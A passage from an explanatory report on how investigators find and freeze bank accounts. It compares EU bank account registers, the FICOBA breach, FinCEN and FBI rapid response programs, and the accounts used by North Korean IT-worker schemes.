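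The problem it is meant to solve remains. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a summary of that summit, lists among its main findings that FIUs receive reports they cannot match across borders. The roughly 170 participants, from FIUs, banks, police forces and other organizations, also concluded that geopolitics was straining the trust that sharing depends on. A tool that reveals fewer names might make FIUs more willing to cooperate anyway.

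The number of accounts such a system would uncover depends on the data FIUs put into it. Spelling would be a bigger problem than in a domestic search, because one country may write names in Cyrillic or Arabic and another in the Latin alphabet. A search by name would also miss accounts in other people's names unless FIUs also compared identifiers such as phone numbers or wallet addresses.

A more basic limit is that the system would compare only people already known to an FIU, so it would miss an ordinary savings account in Portugal that no bank had reported. To find that account, someone would have to search a list of all the country's bank customers.

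## Bank account registers in Europe

European Union law requires every member country to run a bank account register, a national system that shows who holds which account. An investigator can search it for a name and learn which banks to approach, without each bank having to check its own records. The register would show the savings account in Portugal even if no bank had ever reported it. France copies the details of every account into one central database, while Germany leaves them in files at the banks and searches those files remotely.

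### France's central database

France's tax authority, the Direction générale des Finances publiques (DGFiP), runs FICOBA, the national register of bank accounts. According to American Banker's *1.2 million French bank accounts exposed in breach* (2026), France created it to prevent tax evasion, and it covers every bank account, savings account and safe-deposit box opened in the country. FICOBA holds more than 300 million accounts belonging to more than 80 million people, according to The Record's *Attackers breach France’s national bank account database*.

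FICOBA lists each account's number, the holder's name and address, and sometimes a tax number, but no balances or transactions. Tax, customs and law enforcement agencies use it, and some officials in other ministries have their own logins. An official with permission can search it without waiting for a bank or the tax authority to reply, so a search should take minutes. France does not seem to publish how many searches officials make each year.

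### Files at German banks

German banks, asset managers and payment institutions must keep a file of basic account data and update it daily. BaFin, the financial regulator, can retrieve entries from these files. BaFin's *Account information access system* lists the main contents as the account number, the dates the account opened and closed, and the names and birth dates of the holder and anyone else authorized to use it. The file also names any beneficial owner and gives their address if the bank collected it. It does not include balances or turnover, as BaFin explained in a letter about the system.

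A police force or prosecutor sends a request to BaFin, which retrieves the matching entries and passes them on. Bacher and Wolf explain that the system must hide each retrieval from the bank, and so from the customer. A German bank therefore can't respond by closing the account and alerting its owner, as a bank that receives a Section 314(a) list can.

BaFin completed 485,678 retrievals in 2024, 12 percent more than in 2023, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024*. Police forces accounted for 81 percent, prosecutors for 11 percent, and customs and tax authorities for most of the rest. The report gives no response times. The retrieval is automated, so the wait probably depends mostly on how quickly BaFin handles the request.

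In fiscal 2025 FinCEN sent American banks about one name for every 70 German retrievals, although the United States has roughly four times as many people. Several German police forces may look up the same person, so the counts aren't equivalent, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. German police evidently look for accounts in fairly ordinary cases, whereas American investigators must certify that a money laundering case is significant and that other methods have failed.

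If BaFin finds the account of a suspected terrorist who lives in the EU in a search, it may also freeze the account and forbid the bank to carry out transactions, according to BaFin's *Electronic Account Retrieval System*.

Other German authorities request account data through the Federal Central Tax Office, which carried out 1.14 million retrievals in 2021, up from 915,257 in 2019. Basic Tutorials reported that the government did not know what these retrievals had achieved. The tax office passes the results to the requesting authority and hears nothing back. The numbers show that officials find the system convenient, but they are weak evidence that it solves cases.

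### Police access and new types of account

The registers began as an anti-money laundering measure under Directive 2015/849. Directive 2019/1153 then opened them to other investigators. Since August 2021, the 26 countries bound by the second directive have had to let designated authorities search their national register "directly and immediately" when a serious crime case requires it. Each country chooses the authorities but must include its asset recovery office, which traces criminal property. Only designated staff may search the register, and they must do so case by case.

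The European Commission concluded in its July 2026 review that the directive had largely contributed to better police access to financial information. All 26 countries had designated their authorities correctly. Several had not fully written the rules on staff integrity, confidentiality and data security into national law, though some of them followed the rules in practice.

Investigators can now find accounts faster than they can learn what happened in them. Before formal criminal proceedings begin, police in most countries can't ask a bank for information directly. The Commission surveyed 19 law enforcement agencies in 13 countries, and more than two thirds of those it consulted wanted to be able to ask banks directly, mostly to save time. Others preferred to go through the FIU because this keeps their investigations confidential.

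The registers already cover payment accounts, ordinary bank accounts and safe-deposit boxes. Article 16 of the EU's 2024 anti-money laundering directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1640*, will add securities accounts, crypto-asset accounts and virtual IBANs. A virtual IBAN is an international bank account number that redirects payments to another account. EU countries have until July 2027 to write most of the directive into national law.

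Investigators will be able to search for account holders, people who act on their behalf, and the beneficial owners of companies that hold accounts. The registers must also show when each person became an owner or representative and when they stopped being one. Information stays available for five years after an account closes, and in specific cases a country may keep it for up to five more.

The extra names could matter a good deal. In the earlier example of a network with 2,000 accounts, a search of domestic banks could reach 1,800, of which 540 were in the suspect's name and 1,260 in other names. Suppose a fifth of those 1,260 accounts, or 252, belong to companies whose bank records name the suspect as an owner or representative. If the register catches 95 percent of the accounts linked to the suspect, it finds 752:

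(540 + 252) × 0.95 = 752

752 / 2,000 = 0.376, or about 38 percent

A search for account holders alone found 513, or 26 percent. The one-fifth share is a guess, and the gain depends on companies telling their banks the truth about who owns them. The gain also comes from the fields the register records, so asking every bank to search the same fields could achieve the same result.

### Searching other countries' registers

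Investigators can currently search only their own country's register directly, according to a second 2024 directive published by the Council of the European Union. For an account elsewhere in the EU, they have to ask someone in that country, which the European Commission called burdensome and time-consuming when it proposed changing this.

The best figures on this come from Europol, the EU's police agency, which can ask national authorities and FIUs for bank account and financial information. It made more than 160 such requests over 2023 and 2024, with a response rate of 75 percent and an average delay of 50 days. By comparison, American banks have two weeks to answer a Section 314(a) request, and EU law now gives FIUs one working day to answer exceptional and urgent requests from each other.

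The 50-day average is only a rough guide to how long it takes to find an account. Some of Europol's requests may have been for financial analyses, which take longer to prepare than a list of accounts, but the average presumably leaves out requests that nobody answered. Europol still considers the information essential, and has used it to identify unknown suspects and to freeze and recover criminal assets.

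The EU plans to connect the national registers by 10 July 2029 through the bank account registers interconnection system (BARIS), which the Commission will run. FIUs will have immediate access to the information in every connected register. The anti-money laundering directive gave this access only to FIUs, supervisors and the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, so lawmakers passed the companion directive to include the police (Wahl, *New Directive*, 2024). Police access will again be "direct and immediate" and limited to serious crime (European Parliament, *Use of financial and other information*, 2024). Countries must write most of the companion directive into national law by July 2027, and the parts on BARIS by July 2029 (A&O Shearman, *Directive on Cross Border Law Enforcement Access*).

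Once BARIS works, an investigator in Spain will be able to look for a suspect's accounts in Poland without first finding evidence that points there. That would remove the main obstacle to finding foreign accounts through the Egmont Group, at least within the EU. BARIS could also help American investigators, although FinCEN will have no access to it. Egmont members should be able to run the same searches for foreign partners as for themselves, and if EU countries apply this to BARIS, a single request to Luxembourg could cover the whole Union.

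Investigators would still have to obtain the account records. To get them from another EU country, police usually need a European Investigation Order, a formal request between judicial authorities. The other country can take up to 30 days just to recognize it, while criminals can move money across borders in minutes. Some countries let police approach banks directly at an early stage, and these countries told the Commission that they could also share information across borders faster.

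Transaction records can be hard to use because banks supply them in different formats. The Commission planned to adopt a common format in 2026, which would let police combine statements from several banks without retyping or converting them. Crypto companies will have to use the format too.

### What a register misses

A national register covers only accounts at institutions in that country, and BARIS will extend coverage only to the rest of the EU, so an account in Dubai or New York will not appear. Crypto accounts at companies outside the EU have the same problem. Several EU countries told the Commission that these companies do not reply to police requests, even though they serve customers in the EU. A self-hosted wallet involves no institution, so nobody would enter it in a register.

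A register lists an account under its holder's name, even if a suspect also uses it. If the bank knows that the suspect is authorised to use the account, the German files and the registers under the new directive should show the link. If the suspect only has the holder's password, the bank has no link to record. In the example above, this leaves 1,008 reachable accounts that the register can't connect to the suspect.

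Virtual IBANs create a similar gap. A payment company might give each of its 10,000 customers a virtual IBAN, with all of them leading to one account in the company's name. Under the directive, the holder of a virtual IBAN is the holder of the account that receives the money, which here is the payment company. An investigator who has only a customer's name may therefore find nothing, although one who has the number of a suspicious virtual IBAN can trace it to the company and ask which customer uses it.

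The registers also have no required field for phone numbers or devices, which would be especially useful for linking an AI agent's accounts. A country may add other information that its FIU considers essential, but this information would not be searchable through BARIS.

Most registers also leave out balances and transactions. A search might show that a suspect has six accounts without showing that one holds €2 million and the others are empty. Investigators who can get only one freezing order quickly would have to guess which account to freeze. But leaving out this information protects everyone else in the register, because an intruder can't see how much money people have or how they spend it.

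### The FICOBA breach

In late January 2026, someone began searching FICOBA with an official's stolen login. The official worked outside the tax authority and had access because ministries exchange information. The intruder could search the file until 13 February and viewed details of about 1.2 million accounts. The tax authority (DGFiP) announced the breach on 18 February in *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires (FICOBA)* (2026). It said the data consisted of account numbers, names, addresses and some tax numbers, and that it had filed a criminal complaint.

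The finance ministry later told a member of parliament that the intruder had not exploited a software flaw (Assemblée nationale, *Fuite de données personnelles du fichier FICOBA*). The tax authority notified the data protection regulator on 16 February, sent it further details a week later, and contacted the people affected by email or post. It also told their banks which accounts were involved.

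The intruder saw only about 0.4 percent of the accounts in the file and could not move any money. But criminals can use a stolen account number to set up fraudulent direct debits, in which a supposed creditor takes money from the account. The French Banking Federation also warned that criminals might use the details to pose as bank staff and trick customers into revealing passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Data on 1.2 million French bank accounts accessed in registry breach* (2026). The federation advised customers to check their accounts every week and to dispute any fraudulent debit within eight weeks.

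The main argument against a central register is that one breach can expose the customers of every bank instead of just one. In France, a single stolen login gave access to a file covering every bank in the country. Each agency that gains access adds more logins to protect. About 200 designated authorities exchange information under the 2019 directive, and some have hundreds of departments.

The breach also hurt investigators, because the tax authority cut off outside access to FICOBA as soon as it detected the intrusion. Access was still closed when the ministry's answer appeared on 28 April. For more than two months, officials outside the tax authority who relied on their own logins had to find accounts some other way. By contrast, a problem at one American bank would not stop a Section 314(a) search of the others.

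Supporters of registers can reply that better controls would have prevented most of the damage. EU law already requires the operator of a register to log each police search, including the case file, the time, the type of data searched for, the results, the authority and the individual official. Data protection officers must check the logs regularly. These rules should deter an official from looking up a neighbor.

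Logs are less effective against a thief using a stolen login, because they record the name of the official it belongs to. A person or software has to notice that the searches look wrong. Even if the intrusion lasted three weeks, the intruder viewed an average of more than 57,000 accounts a day. The authorities that search through BaFin make about 1,300 retrievals a day in total. One retrieval can return several accounts, but no official working case by case needs to view close to 57,000 a day. A daily limit of a few hundred accounts per login, with a supervisor's approval for more, would have contained the breach without slowing normal investigations.

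The evidence on whether governments will run such controls well is mixed. The Commission found two countries in which the authorities that search the register also keep the logs, so in effect they monitor themselves. In some other countries, national law doesn't require the logs to include every detail they should. The French ministry said it was working to secure outside access. As an example of its wider efforts, it mentioned a second login step it introduced for taxpayers in June 2025. That step protects taxpayers' own accounts, but the FICOBA intruder got in through an official's account.

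The same tax authority suffered further intrusions in June and July 2026, again through stolen logins. It detected the intrusions but learned of the data theft only after the hacker claimed responsibility in August, according to *Fuite de données de la DGFIP*, a member's question to the Assemblée nationale. According to another member's question, at least 678,000 people and businesses were affected. These intrusions involved other tax data, but they weaken the argument that the FICOBA breach was a one-time lapse.

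### Whether the United States should have one

The breach bears on the American debate over financial privacy, but the basic objection to a register would remain even if nobody ever broke into it. Unlike a Section 314(a) list, which names people whom an agency suspects of a crime, a register names everyone with a bank account. The government would know where each person banks, which can reveal, for example, their employer or church, because some American credit unions serve only one employer's staff or one church's members.

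The Constitution might not prevent the United States from creating a similar register. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, does not protect customers' interest in the records their bank keeps about them. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which limits how federal agencies obtain those records. Congress would at least have to decide who could search a register and for what purposes.

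Privacy advocates could also point to how quickly Germany's searches have grown. In 2011 authorities looked up the account data of about 63,000 people, according to a Deutscher Bundestag (2012) document in which members of parliament complained that an exceptional measure was becoming more common. Ten years later the tax office carried out 1.14 million retrievals. The first figure is for people and the second for searches, but the increase is still enormous. Officials have little reason to save searches for serious cases once each one takes minutes and costs almost nothing.

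The practical case for a register is strong, though:

| | Section 314(a) search | European register under the 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Longest normal wait | About 28 days after approval | Immediate for designated authorities |
| Closed accounts | Previous 12 months | At least five years after closing |
| Transactions without an account | Previous six months | Not included |
| Who learns the suspect's name | Nearly 14,000 institutions | Officials who can see the search or its log |
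| Whose details the system holds | Suspects | Every account holder |

A register would also make it much less uncertain what a bank's silence means, because an empty result from a complete register shows that no covered bank has entered an account under that name. The investigator could repeat the search every morning to catch new accounts. A register search would also be better for suspects who turn out to be innocent, because their names would not be sent to thousands of banks.

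The German design would probably suit the United States better than the French one. Each bank would keep a standard file, and FinCEN would query the files when it approved a request. The government would hold no national list for a thief to copy. That design alone would not stop someone with a stolen login, since the French intruder searched the system as an official would. FinCEN could reduce that risk by running every search itself instead of giving logins to hundreds of agencies.

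Nearly 14,000 institutions would have to build and update these files, which would burden small banks. They would save some of the time they now spend on Section 314(a), but probably not enough to cover the initial cost. Congress could start with the largest banks, which hold most accounts, and leave the others on the existing system.

FinCEN could keep its current conditions for requests and still answer far sooner. It received about four requests per working day in fiscal 2025, few enough for a person to read each one before running the search. If US authorities searched as often, relative to population, as the authorities that use BaFin, they would run almost two million searches a year. Nobody could review that many carefully, so the limits on who may ask would matter more than the choice of database.

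## Rapid response programs for stolen money

A search of a European register or of American banks normally starts with a name. A fraud victim can often give the police the number of the account that received the money, which is more precise. The receiving bank can look up that number immediately and hold whatever is left. In the United States, the FBI handles requests to hold money sent to an American account and works with FinCEN when the money went abroad.

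### FinCEN's Rapid Response Program

FinCEN started its Rapid Response Program in 2015. A typical case is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive by email to redirect a payment. Suppose an American company pays a fake invoice into an account in Hong Kong. FinCEN set out what happens next in an April 2026 fact sheet:

1. The company alerts its bank. The company or the bank also files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) or the Secret Service, because victims cannot apply to FinCEN themselves.
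2. Law enforcement reviews the complaint and refers the case to FinCEN.
3. FinCEN sends the details to the FIU in Hong Kong and encourages it to stop the payment and return the money.
4. If the money is still there and local law allows it, the FIU or the bank holds it. FinCEN passes any news back to the American investigators.

The complaint has to include the names and numbers of both accounts, the two banks and their countries, the date and amount of the payment, and a summary of the fraud. It doesn't have to identify the thief. FinCEN also asks for email addresses, device numbers and crypto wallet addresses if the bank has them. FinCEN can start without these, but they are more useful than the account number for finding the thief's other accounts.

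FinCEN cannot order a foreign bank to hold anything, so the result depends on the powers and goodwill of the foreign FIU. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN reported these results:

| Rapid Response Program, fiscal 2025 | Amount | Share of money reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stolen money reported in 392 referrals | Over $362.6 million | 100% |
| Frozen by foreign partners | $182.2 million | 50% |
| Returned to victims | $95.5 million | 26% |

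The average referral involved about $925,000 and two payments. Business email compromise accounted for half of the frozen money. Partners had frozen but not returned $86.7 million. Some of that may still reach the victims, but a foreign court may first have to decide who owns it.

In 2022 FinCEN announced that the program had helped recover more than $1.1 billion since it began, but its fiscal 2025 review lists only $991 million returned to victims since 2015. The total returned cannot have fallen, so the earlier figure probably included money that partners had frozen but not yet sent back.

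### The FBI's Recovery Asset Team

The FBI set up its Recovery Asset Team in February 2018 to freeze stolen money in American accounts. The team warns a designated person at the receiving bank of the fraud and asks the bank to freeze the account, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Once the bank answers, the team informs the local FBI office.

For payments abroad, the team first checks that the complaint is complete and meets certain thresholds. The team then sends the case to FinCEN, the FBI's representatives abroad and the local FBI office, as the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* explains.

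The team froze 58 percent of the money at stake in the cases it took on in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026).

| Recovery Asset Team, 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payments to American accounts | 3,574 | $833.0 million | $507.0 million | 61% |
| Payments abroad | 326 | $331.0 million | $172.0 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,163.9 million | $679.0 million | 58% |

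The FBI does not give the amount of attempted theft or the success rate for payments abroad, but both follow from its other figures. The resulting success rate of 52 percent is close to FinCEN's 50 percent, as one would expect, because the two agencies work on many of the same cases. Adding their totals would count those cases twice.

The success rate is the money frozen divided by the money the thieves tried to take. If the team froze all of one $6 million theft and nothing from nine $100,000 thefts, its rate would be 87 percent, although nine of the ten victims would get nothing. The rate for victims aged 60 and over was 50 percent.

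The rate also leaves out every complaint the team did not pursue. In 2025 IC3 received more than 80,000 complaints about just two kinds of scam, fake technical support and impersonation of government officials, with losses above $2.9 billion. The team started its process in 3,900 incidents of all kinds. A typical fraud victim's chance of getting money frozen is therefore much lower than 58 percent.

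### Why a known payment is faster to follow

In a rapid response program, one bank checks one account number, whereas a Section 314(a) request goes to thousands of banks. The victim wants the police to see the payment, so investigators don't need a subpoena to learn where the money first went. They also don't have to meet the conditions for a Section 314(a) request.

Knowing whom to call also saves time. In August 2025 the FBI team received a complaint from people who had wired more than $449,000 for a house after getting an email that impersonated their attorneys. They had reported the fraud to their own bank, and their real attorneys had tried to contact the receiving bank without success. The team asked the receiving bank to freeze the account, and the bank confirmed that the full amount was still there and on hold.

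This approach would suit an AI agent that stole money, because investigators could begin before they knew that an AI was involved or who operated it. It would not help if the agent had earned its money or received it from its operator, because there would be no victim to report a payment.

### How quickly a victim has to report

FinCEN advises victims to report a fraudulent wire transfer to law enforcement within 72 hours, when FinCEN is most likely to stop or recover the money. The American Land Title Association's notice *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019) lists the same 72-hour limit as a condition for using the FBI's international process. The transfer also had to be at least $50,000, and the victim's bank had to have sent a recall notice over SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments.

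The 72 hours may therefore have begun partly as a rule for deciding which cases to accept. FinCEN does not break down its results by how long victims waited to report, so we can't tell from its figures whether the odds of recovery drop sharply after the third day or decline steadily from the start. A steady decline seems more likely.

The closest comparison comes from the Egmont Group, which launched its own rapid response program for online fraud in February 2024. *Strengthening International Cooperation to Tackle Cybercrime* reports that the program has a 70 percent success rate when someone acts within 24 hours. That is well above FinCEN's overall 50 percent and fits the idea that speed matters. But the Egmont Group does not define success or give a rate for slower cases, and victims who notice a theft within hours may differ in other ways, such as having better banks.

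The time available to recover stolen money varies widely. Malaysia's home minister has said that 80 to 90 percent of a victim's money can disappear within three to ten minutes in some cases, according to The Sun Daily's *NSRC Hotline 997 critical in fighting rapid online scams* (2026). A commodity firm in Singapore sent $42.3 million to a fake supplier's account in Timor-Leste and discovered the fraud four days later. Singapore's police received an answer from abroad two days after that, according to Security on Screen's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*. Authorities in Timor-Leste froze about $39 million and later recovered another $2 million, according to the Egmont Group's *Record-Breaking Recovery*.

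The police in that case used Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), a channel INTERPOL launched in 2022 to help its 196 member countries stop payments. The two countries' FIUs also exchanged information over the Egmont Group's network. In another case, Korean police used I-GRIP to ask the United Arab Emirates to stop $3.91 million that a steel company had sent to Dubai, and the company got all of it back, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*. GDN Online reported that Singapore and Oman used I-GRIP to block a $6.6 million transfer in 2026. We can't tell from these cases how often the channel works, because INTERPOL publicizes its successes.

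Seventy-two hours is a reasonable rule of thumb for a large international wire, because a thief may struggle to move millions of dollars without a bank asking questions. It is probably far too long for a few thousand dollars sent by instant payment.

### Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre

Singapore cut the time needed to freeze an account by putting bank staff and police in the same office. When the police opened the Anti-Scam Centre in 2019, a freeze took 14 to 60 days. By March 2023, with staff from six banks on site, the centre could freeze an account within a day, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's article *Anti-Scam Centre of the Singapore Police Force*. The number of banks has since risen to seven. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Measures to Curb Money Mule Activities* still gives a day as the typical time, with some freezes taking only hours.

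The arrangement also makes it easier to follow money between banks. If a victim's payment has already left the first bank, an employee of that bank can tell the police where it went, and someone from the second bank may be sitting nearby. Each of those steps could take weeks in an exchange between FIUs.

In 2025 the police froze more than 15,000 bank accounts after reports to the centre. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, they recovered about S$140.5 million, including S$22.8 million in cryptocurrency. "Recovered" here means frozen before the money moved on and became untraceable, so some of it may not have reached the victims yet.

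The S$140.5 million is about 15 percent of the S$913.1 million that victims lost to scams that year. This rate isn't directly comparable with the FBI's 58 percent, because the Singaporean figure covers every reported scam loss, including card fraud and thousands of small cases, while the FBI counts only the incidents its team took on. For reports that reached the Anti-Scam Centre between June 2019 and 2022, GASA gives a recovery rate of 25 percent.

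Other countries are interested in the model. INTERPOL issued guidelines in March 2026 on setting up national anti-scam centres, and GCFFC recommended in October that countries adopt them, citing Singapore and Hong Kong as examples. The United States could not seat staff from nearly 14,000 institutions in one office, but it could start with the largest banks and give the others a direct line, much as Singapore's police do with more than 180 partner institutions.

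### Where the trail ends

These programs exist to return money, and they can do that well while finding very few of a thief's accounts. If the first bank freezes the full amount, the police recover all the money but learn of only one account. They have no reason to ask about other accounts unless someone opens a wider investigation.

If the money has moved, the FBI team can ask the next bank to freeze it, but only if someone tells the team about that second transfer when the process starts. The money is hard to trace once a thief withdraws it as cash. If the thief buys cryptocurrency, the trail moves onto a blockchain, where investigators need different tools. Splitting the money is also a problem. In thefts from hijacked bank accounts, the FBI has seen 50 or more payments go to different accounts at several banks at the same time.

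The name on the receiving account may also belong to someone other than the thief. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI team had the account frozen and found that other victims had sent money there too. The team then learned that the account's owner was also a scam victim and had instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A Section 314(a) search for the owner would have found a victim's accounts.

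The following month, a city government in Oregon lost more than $6 million, and the team found that the receiving account was the same one already in its records. Because of the earlier warning, the receiving bank questioned the new payment and contacted the city's bank, which recalled the money. An investigator could use such records to connect thefts that seem unrelated, even without knowing who was behind them.

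With enough victims, trails can reveal a fair part of a network. In the earlier example of 2,000 accounts, suppose victims report payments to 80 different accounts, each of which sent money on to three others in the network, with no overlap. If banks identify half of those later accounts, investigators learn of 200 in all:

80 + (80 × 3 × 0.5) = 200

That is only 10 percent of the network, compared with 26 percent for the search by name. But if 70 percent of the 200 accounts are in other people's names, the name search could not find 140 of them. Together the two methods would find 653 accounts, or about 33 percent of the network.

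Police can find many mule accounts when they look for them, but often too late to save much money. In 2025, Singapore and six other jurisdictions ran two joint operations that froze more than 36,000 bank accounts and seized about S$28.2 million, less than S$800 per account. The accounts' records may be more useful to investigators than their balances, since the records show where the rest of the money went.

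Following those records up to the organizers is much harder. In *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing*, FATF found that most of Singapore's money laundering sanctions fell on low-level mules rather than professional syndicates. Mules are easier to catch because the accounts are in their names.

Singapore's government has proposed using each disabled account to look for related ones. Under the plan described in the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Second Reading of the Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill*, police could order a company to disable an account for up to 30 days and share its details with other companies. Those companies could then check their customers for related accounts, such as any that had exchanged money with it. This would resemble the sharing American banks do under Section 314(b), except that the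 police would start it and would already have disabled the first account. Disabling that account could alert the person behind the network.

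## North Korea's accounts: other people's names and crypto wallets

North Korea can hardly open an American bank account in its own name. In 2016 FinCEN effectively barred North Korean banks, and anyone acting for them, from making dollar transactions in the United States. American banks also refuse to knowingly process wires involving the country. Yet North Korea has sent thousands of skilled IT workers abroad to earn money for its weapons programs, according to the Department of Justice indictment *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, unsealed in May 2024. Many of them take remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities, and their wages often go into accounts in someone else's name. North Korea also steals cryptocurrency and moves it through wallets that carry no name.

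### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

In March 2020 someone contacted Chapman, an American, through LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company. She later ran a laptop farm for about three years. Employers mailed laptops to her home, believing their new employees lived there, and the workers used the laptops remotely from abroad.

By July 2025 investigators had linked the scheme to 309 American companies, 68 stolen identities and more than $17 million in revenue, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Chapman pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. According to Fortune (2025), prosecutors wrote that identity theft victims had false tax debts in their names, and that one could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number.

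Prosecutors described several places where the wages arrived or were due to arrive:

- Various American companies paid about $990,000 into an account that someone using the name Jiho Han held at a foreign money transmitter with a New York branch.
- Chapman deposited 17 paychecks, made out to nine different names and worth about $61,000, in her own account at an American bank.
- One company paid about $28,000 in wages for "Weichong C." directly into her account at a second bank.
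- A worker using the name "Jerry P." gave Chapman the details of an account at a third bank, which belonged to someone called Anastasiia D.

The first three sums total about $1.08 million, roughly 6 percent of the $17 million. Investigators may have traced much more, since prosecutors need only enough transactions to prove their charges.

### What a search for a name would have found

If an investigator had suspected one of these workers in 2022 and sent a Section 314(a) request to American banks, the result would have depended on whose name was in the request.

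Searching for a worker's true name would probably have found no accounts, except those of strangers who shared it. One worker told Chapman his "real full name," which was Chinese, but prosecutors did not describe any account in a worker's true name. Investigators often had no true name to search for. Prosecutors charged three of Chapman's alleged partners as John Does with aliases, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about them and a fourth person, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024).

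A search for the stolen identity could have misled the investigator, because the banks would have correctly matched the name and Social Security number to the victim's own accounts.

An investigator who searched for Chapman's name would have found at least five accounts, two at banks and three at a payment company. But the investigator would have needed to know about her first, and Han's account received about eleven times as much in wages as her two bank accounts did.

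A second case shows how much depends on whether a search covers companies. Kejia Wang, an American in New Jersey, helped workers get jobs at more than 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024, which brought in at least $5 million. He set up two shell companies, Hopana Tech and Tony WKJ, that posed as software developers. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* (2025) gives enough detail to sort about $3.1 million of the employers' payments by the name on the receiving account:

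| Account holder | Received from employers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tony WKJ | $1,988,000 | 64% |
| Hopana Tech | $465,000 | 15% |
| Overseas conspirators | $408,000 | 13% |
| Kejia Wang | $238,000 | 8% |

A search for accounts in Wang's own name would have covered only 8 percent of this money, and including his two companies would have raised that to 87 percent. The earlier example of a 2,000-account network assumed that 30 percent of the accounts were in the suspect's name, which looks high for someone like Wang unless company accounts are counted. But these figures for Wang are shares of money, not of accounts, and they leave out any money prosecutors did not list.

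The overseas accounts were harder to recognize. A worker posing as "Thomas H." gave his employer details that looked like those of an ordinary American bank account. They were actually for an account at a money transfer service in the name of Mengting Liu, who lived in Taiwan. The employer paid about $199,000 into it over 16 months. Prosecutors found that another $151,000 went to accounts of conspirators they had not identified.

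Most of the money that left Wang's companies went to China, where American investigators have little reach. Prosecutors listed about $1.26 million in transfers from the two companies to recipients abroad. About 77 percent went to nine company names that begin with "Shenyang," a city in northeastern China, at two Chinese banks. Investigators got new names to search for from the wires, but mainland China does not belong to the Egmont Group.

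### What linked the accounts

Chapman's home address connected the workers better than any name did. Dozens of supposedly unrelated employees had their laptops sent there, and some told their employers they lived there. A bank might never have seen the connection, because the address appeared mainly in the records of employers and delivery companies.

Accounts in the names of Haoran Xu and Chunji Jin, two of the people who received money from the scheme, listed addresses in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Chapman shipped laptops to both of them there. An investigator comparing shipping labels with payment accounts could have connected the laptops to the money.

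Email addresses would have helped too. A conspirator opened two accounts at a payment company with Chapman's identity and debit cards but a worker's email address. Searching for that address could have led from Chapman to the worker, whereas her name led only to her. As with the device numbers that banks can share under Section 314(b), this works only if the institution keeps email addresses and can search them.

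The government also had a clue in E-Verify, the system employers use to check that a new employee may work in the United States. Employers submitted the identity of "Lee Y." 14 times in about 13 months. The system compares an employee's details with government records, so a stolen identity can pass if the details are real. A rule that flagged people who seemed to start a new job every month would have caught this identity, but it would also have flagged some honest contractors.

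Chapman's files held the fullest directory of the network. Her invoice for February 2022 listed fees for 15 identities at 17 companies. When investigators searched her home in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops, along with notes showing the company and identity associated with each. With those lists, investigators could ask employers where they had sent each person's pay. Searching her home may well have revealed more accounts than asking every bank in the country would have.

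### How the schemes came to light

The charging documents do not show what first led investigators to Chapman or Wang, but they do show that two financial companies noticed the same problem within about a week of each other, with very different consequences.

On 27 September 2023, an employee of a payment company emailed Wang to ask why Tony WKJ had received money in the name of "Wandee C." Wang replied that Wandee C. was one of his engineers, outsourced to another firm. But Tony WKJ had no employees, and the name belonged to a victim of identity theft. Employers kept paying into the account until August 2024.

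In early October one of Chapman's banks questioned wages that had arrived for someone called Andy, and wanted Andy himself to confirm that the money was meant for her account. Chapman and a worker spent two weeks trying to satisfy the bank, which then told her she was losing her account. The same bank had accepted wages for "Weichong C." in 2022.

The bank's questions came so close in time to the search of Chapman's home that investigators were probably already looking into her. The investigators may have prompted the bank to look, as subpoenas seem to have prompted TD Bank in earlier cases. SARs are confidential, so the public can't tell whether either company filed one.

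Government agencies noticed some of the workers much sooner. A worker using the identity "Dong C." joined a video meeting at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and could do little more than introduce himself. The agency decided to drop him within five days. Two others tried for contract jobs at the Department of Homeland Security but never got through its fingerprint checks. A bank that opens accounts online usually doesn't meet customers by video or take their fingerprints, and fingerprinting every customer would be a very heavy burden for the sake of catching a few impostors.

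### What investigators found late

In May 2024, seven months after investigators searched Chapman's home, prosecutors announced the charges against her and put the scheme's revenue at $6.8 million or more. Fourteen months later the figure was over $17 million, which means the first total left out most of the money they eventually counted. The number of companies had barely changed, so investigators had probably obtained fuller pay records from employers they already knew about.

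They recovered little of it. The indictment listed these seizures:

| Where the money was | Seized |
|---|---:|
| Employers, staffing firms and payroll companies | $130,121 |
| Chapman's two bank accounts | $11,885 |
| Han's account | $6,072 |

Investigators found that less than 1 percent of the roughly $990,000 that had entered Han's account was still there. The rest had already moved to other accounts at the same money transmitter. They did much better with the employers, who still held unpaid wages. For recovering money, finding payments that haven't yet been made can therefore be more useful than finding the account that received earlier ones.

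The same thing happened in Wang's case. *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions* described searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts. The accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars, under 2 percent of the $5 million or more that the scheme earned. Investigators seized them in June 2025, eight months after they first searched locations connected to the case. The scheme may also have used accounts that investigators didn't find.

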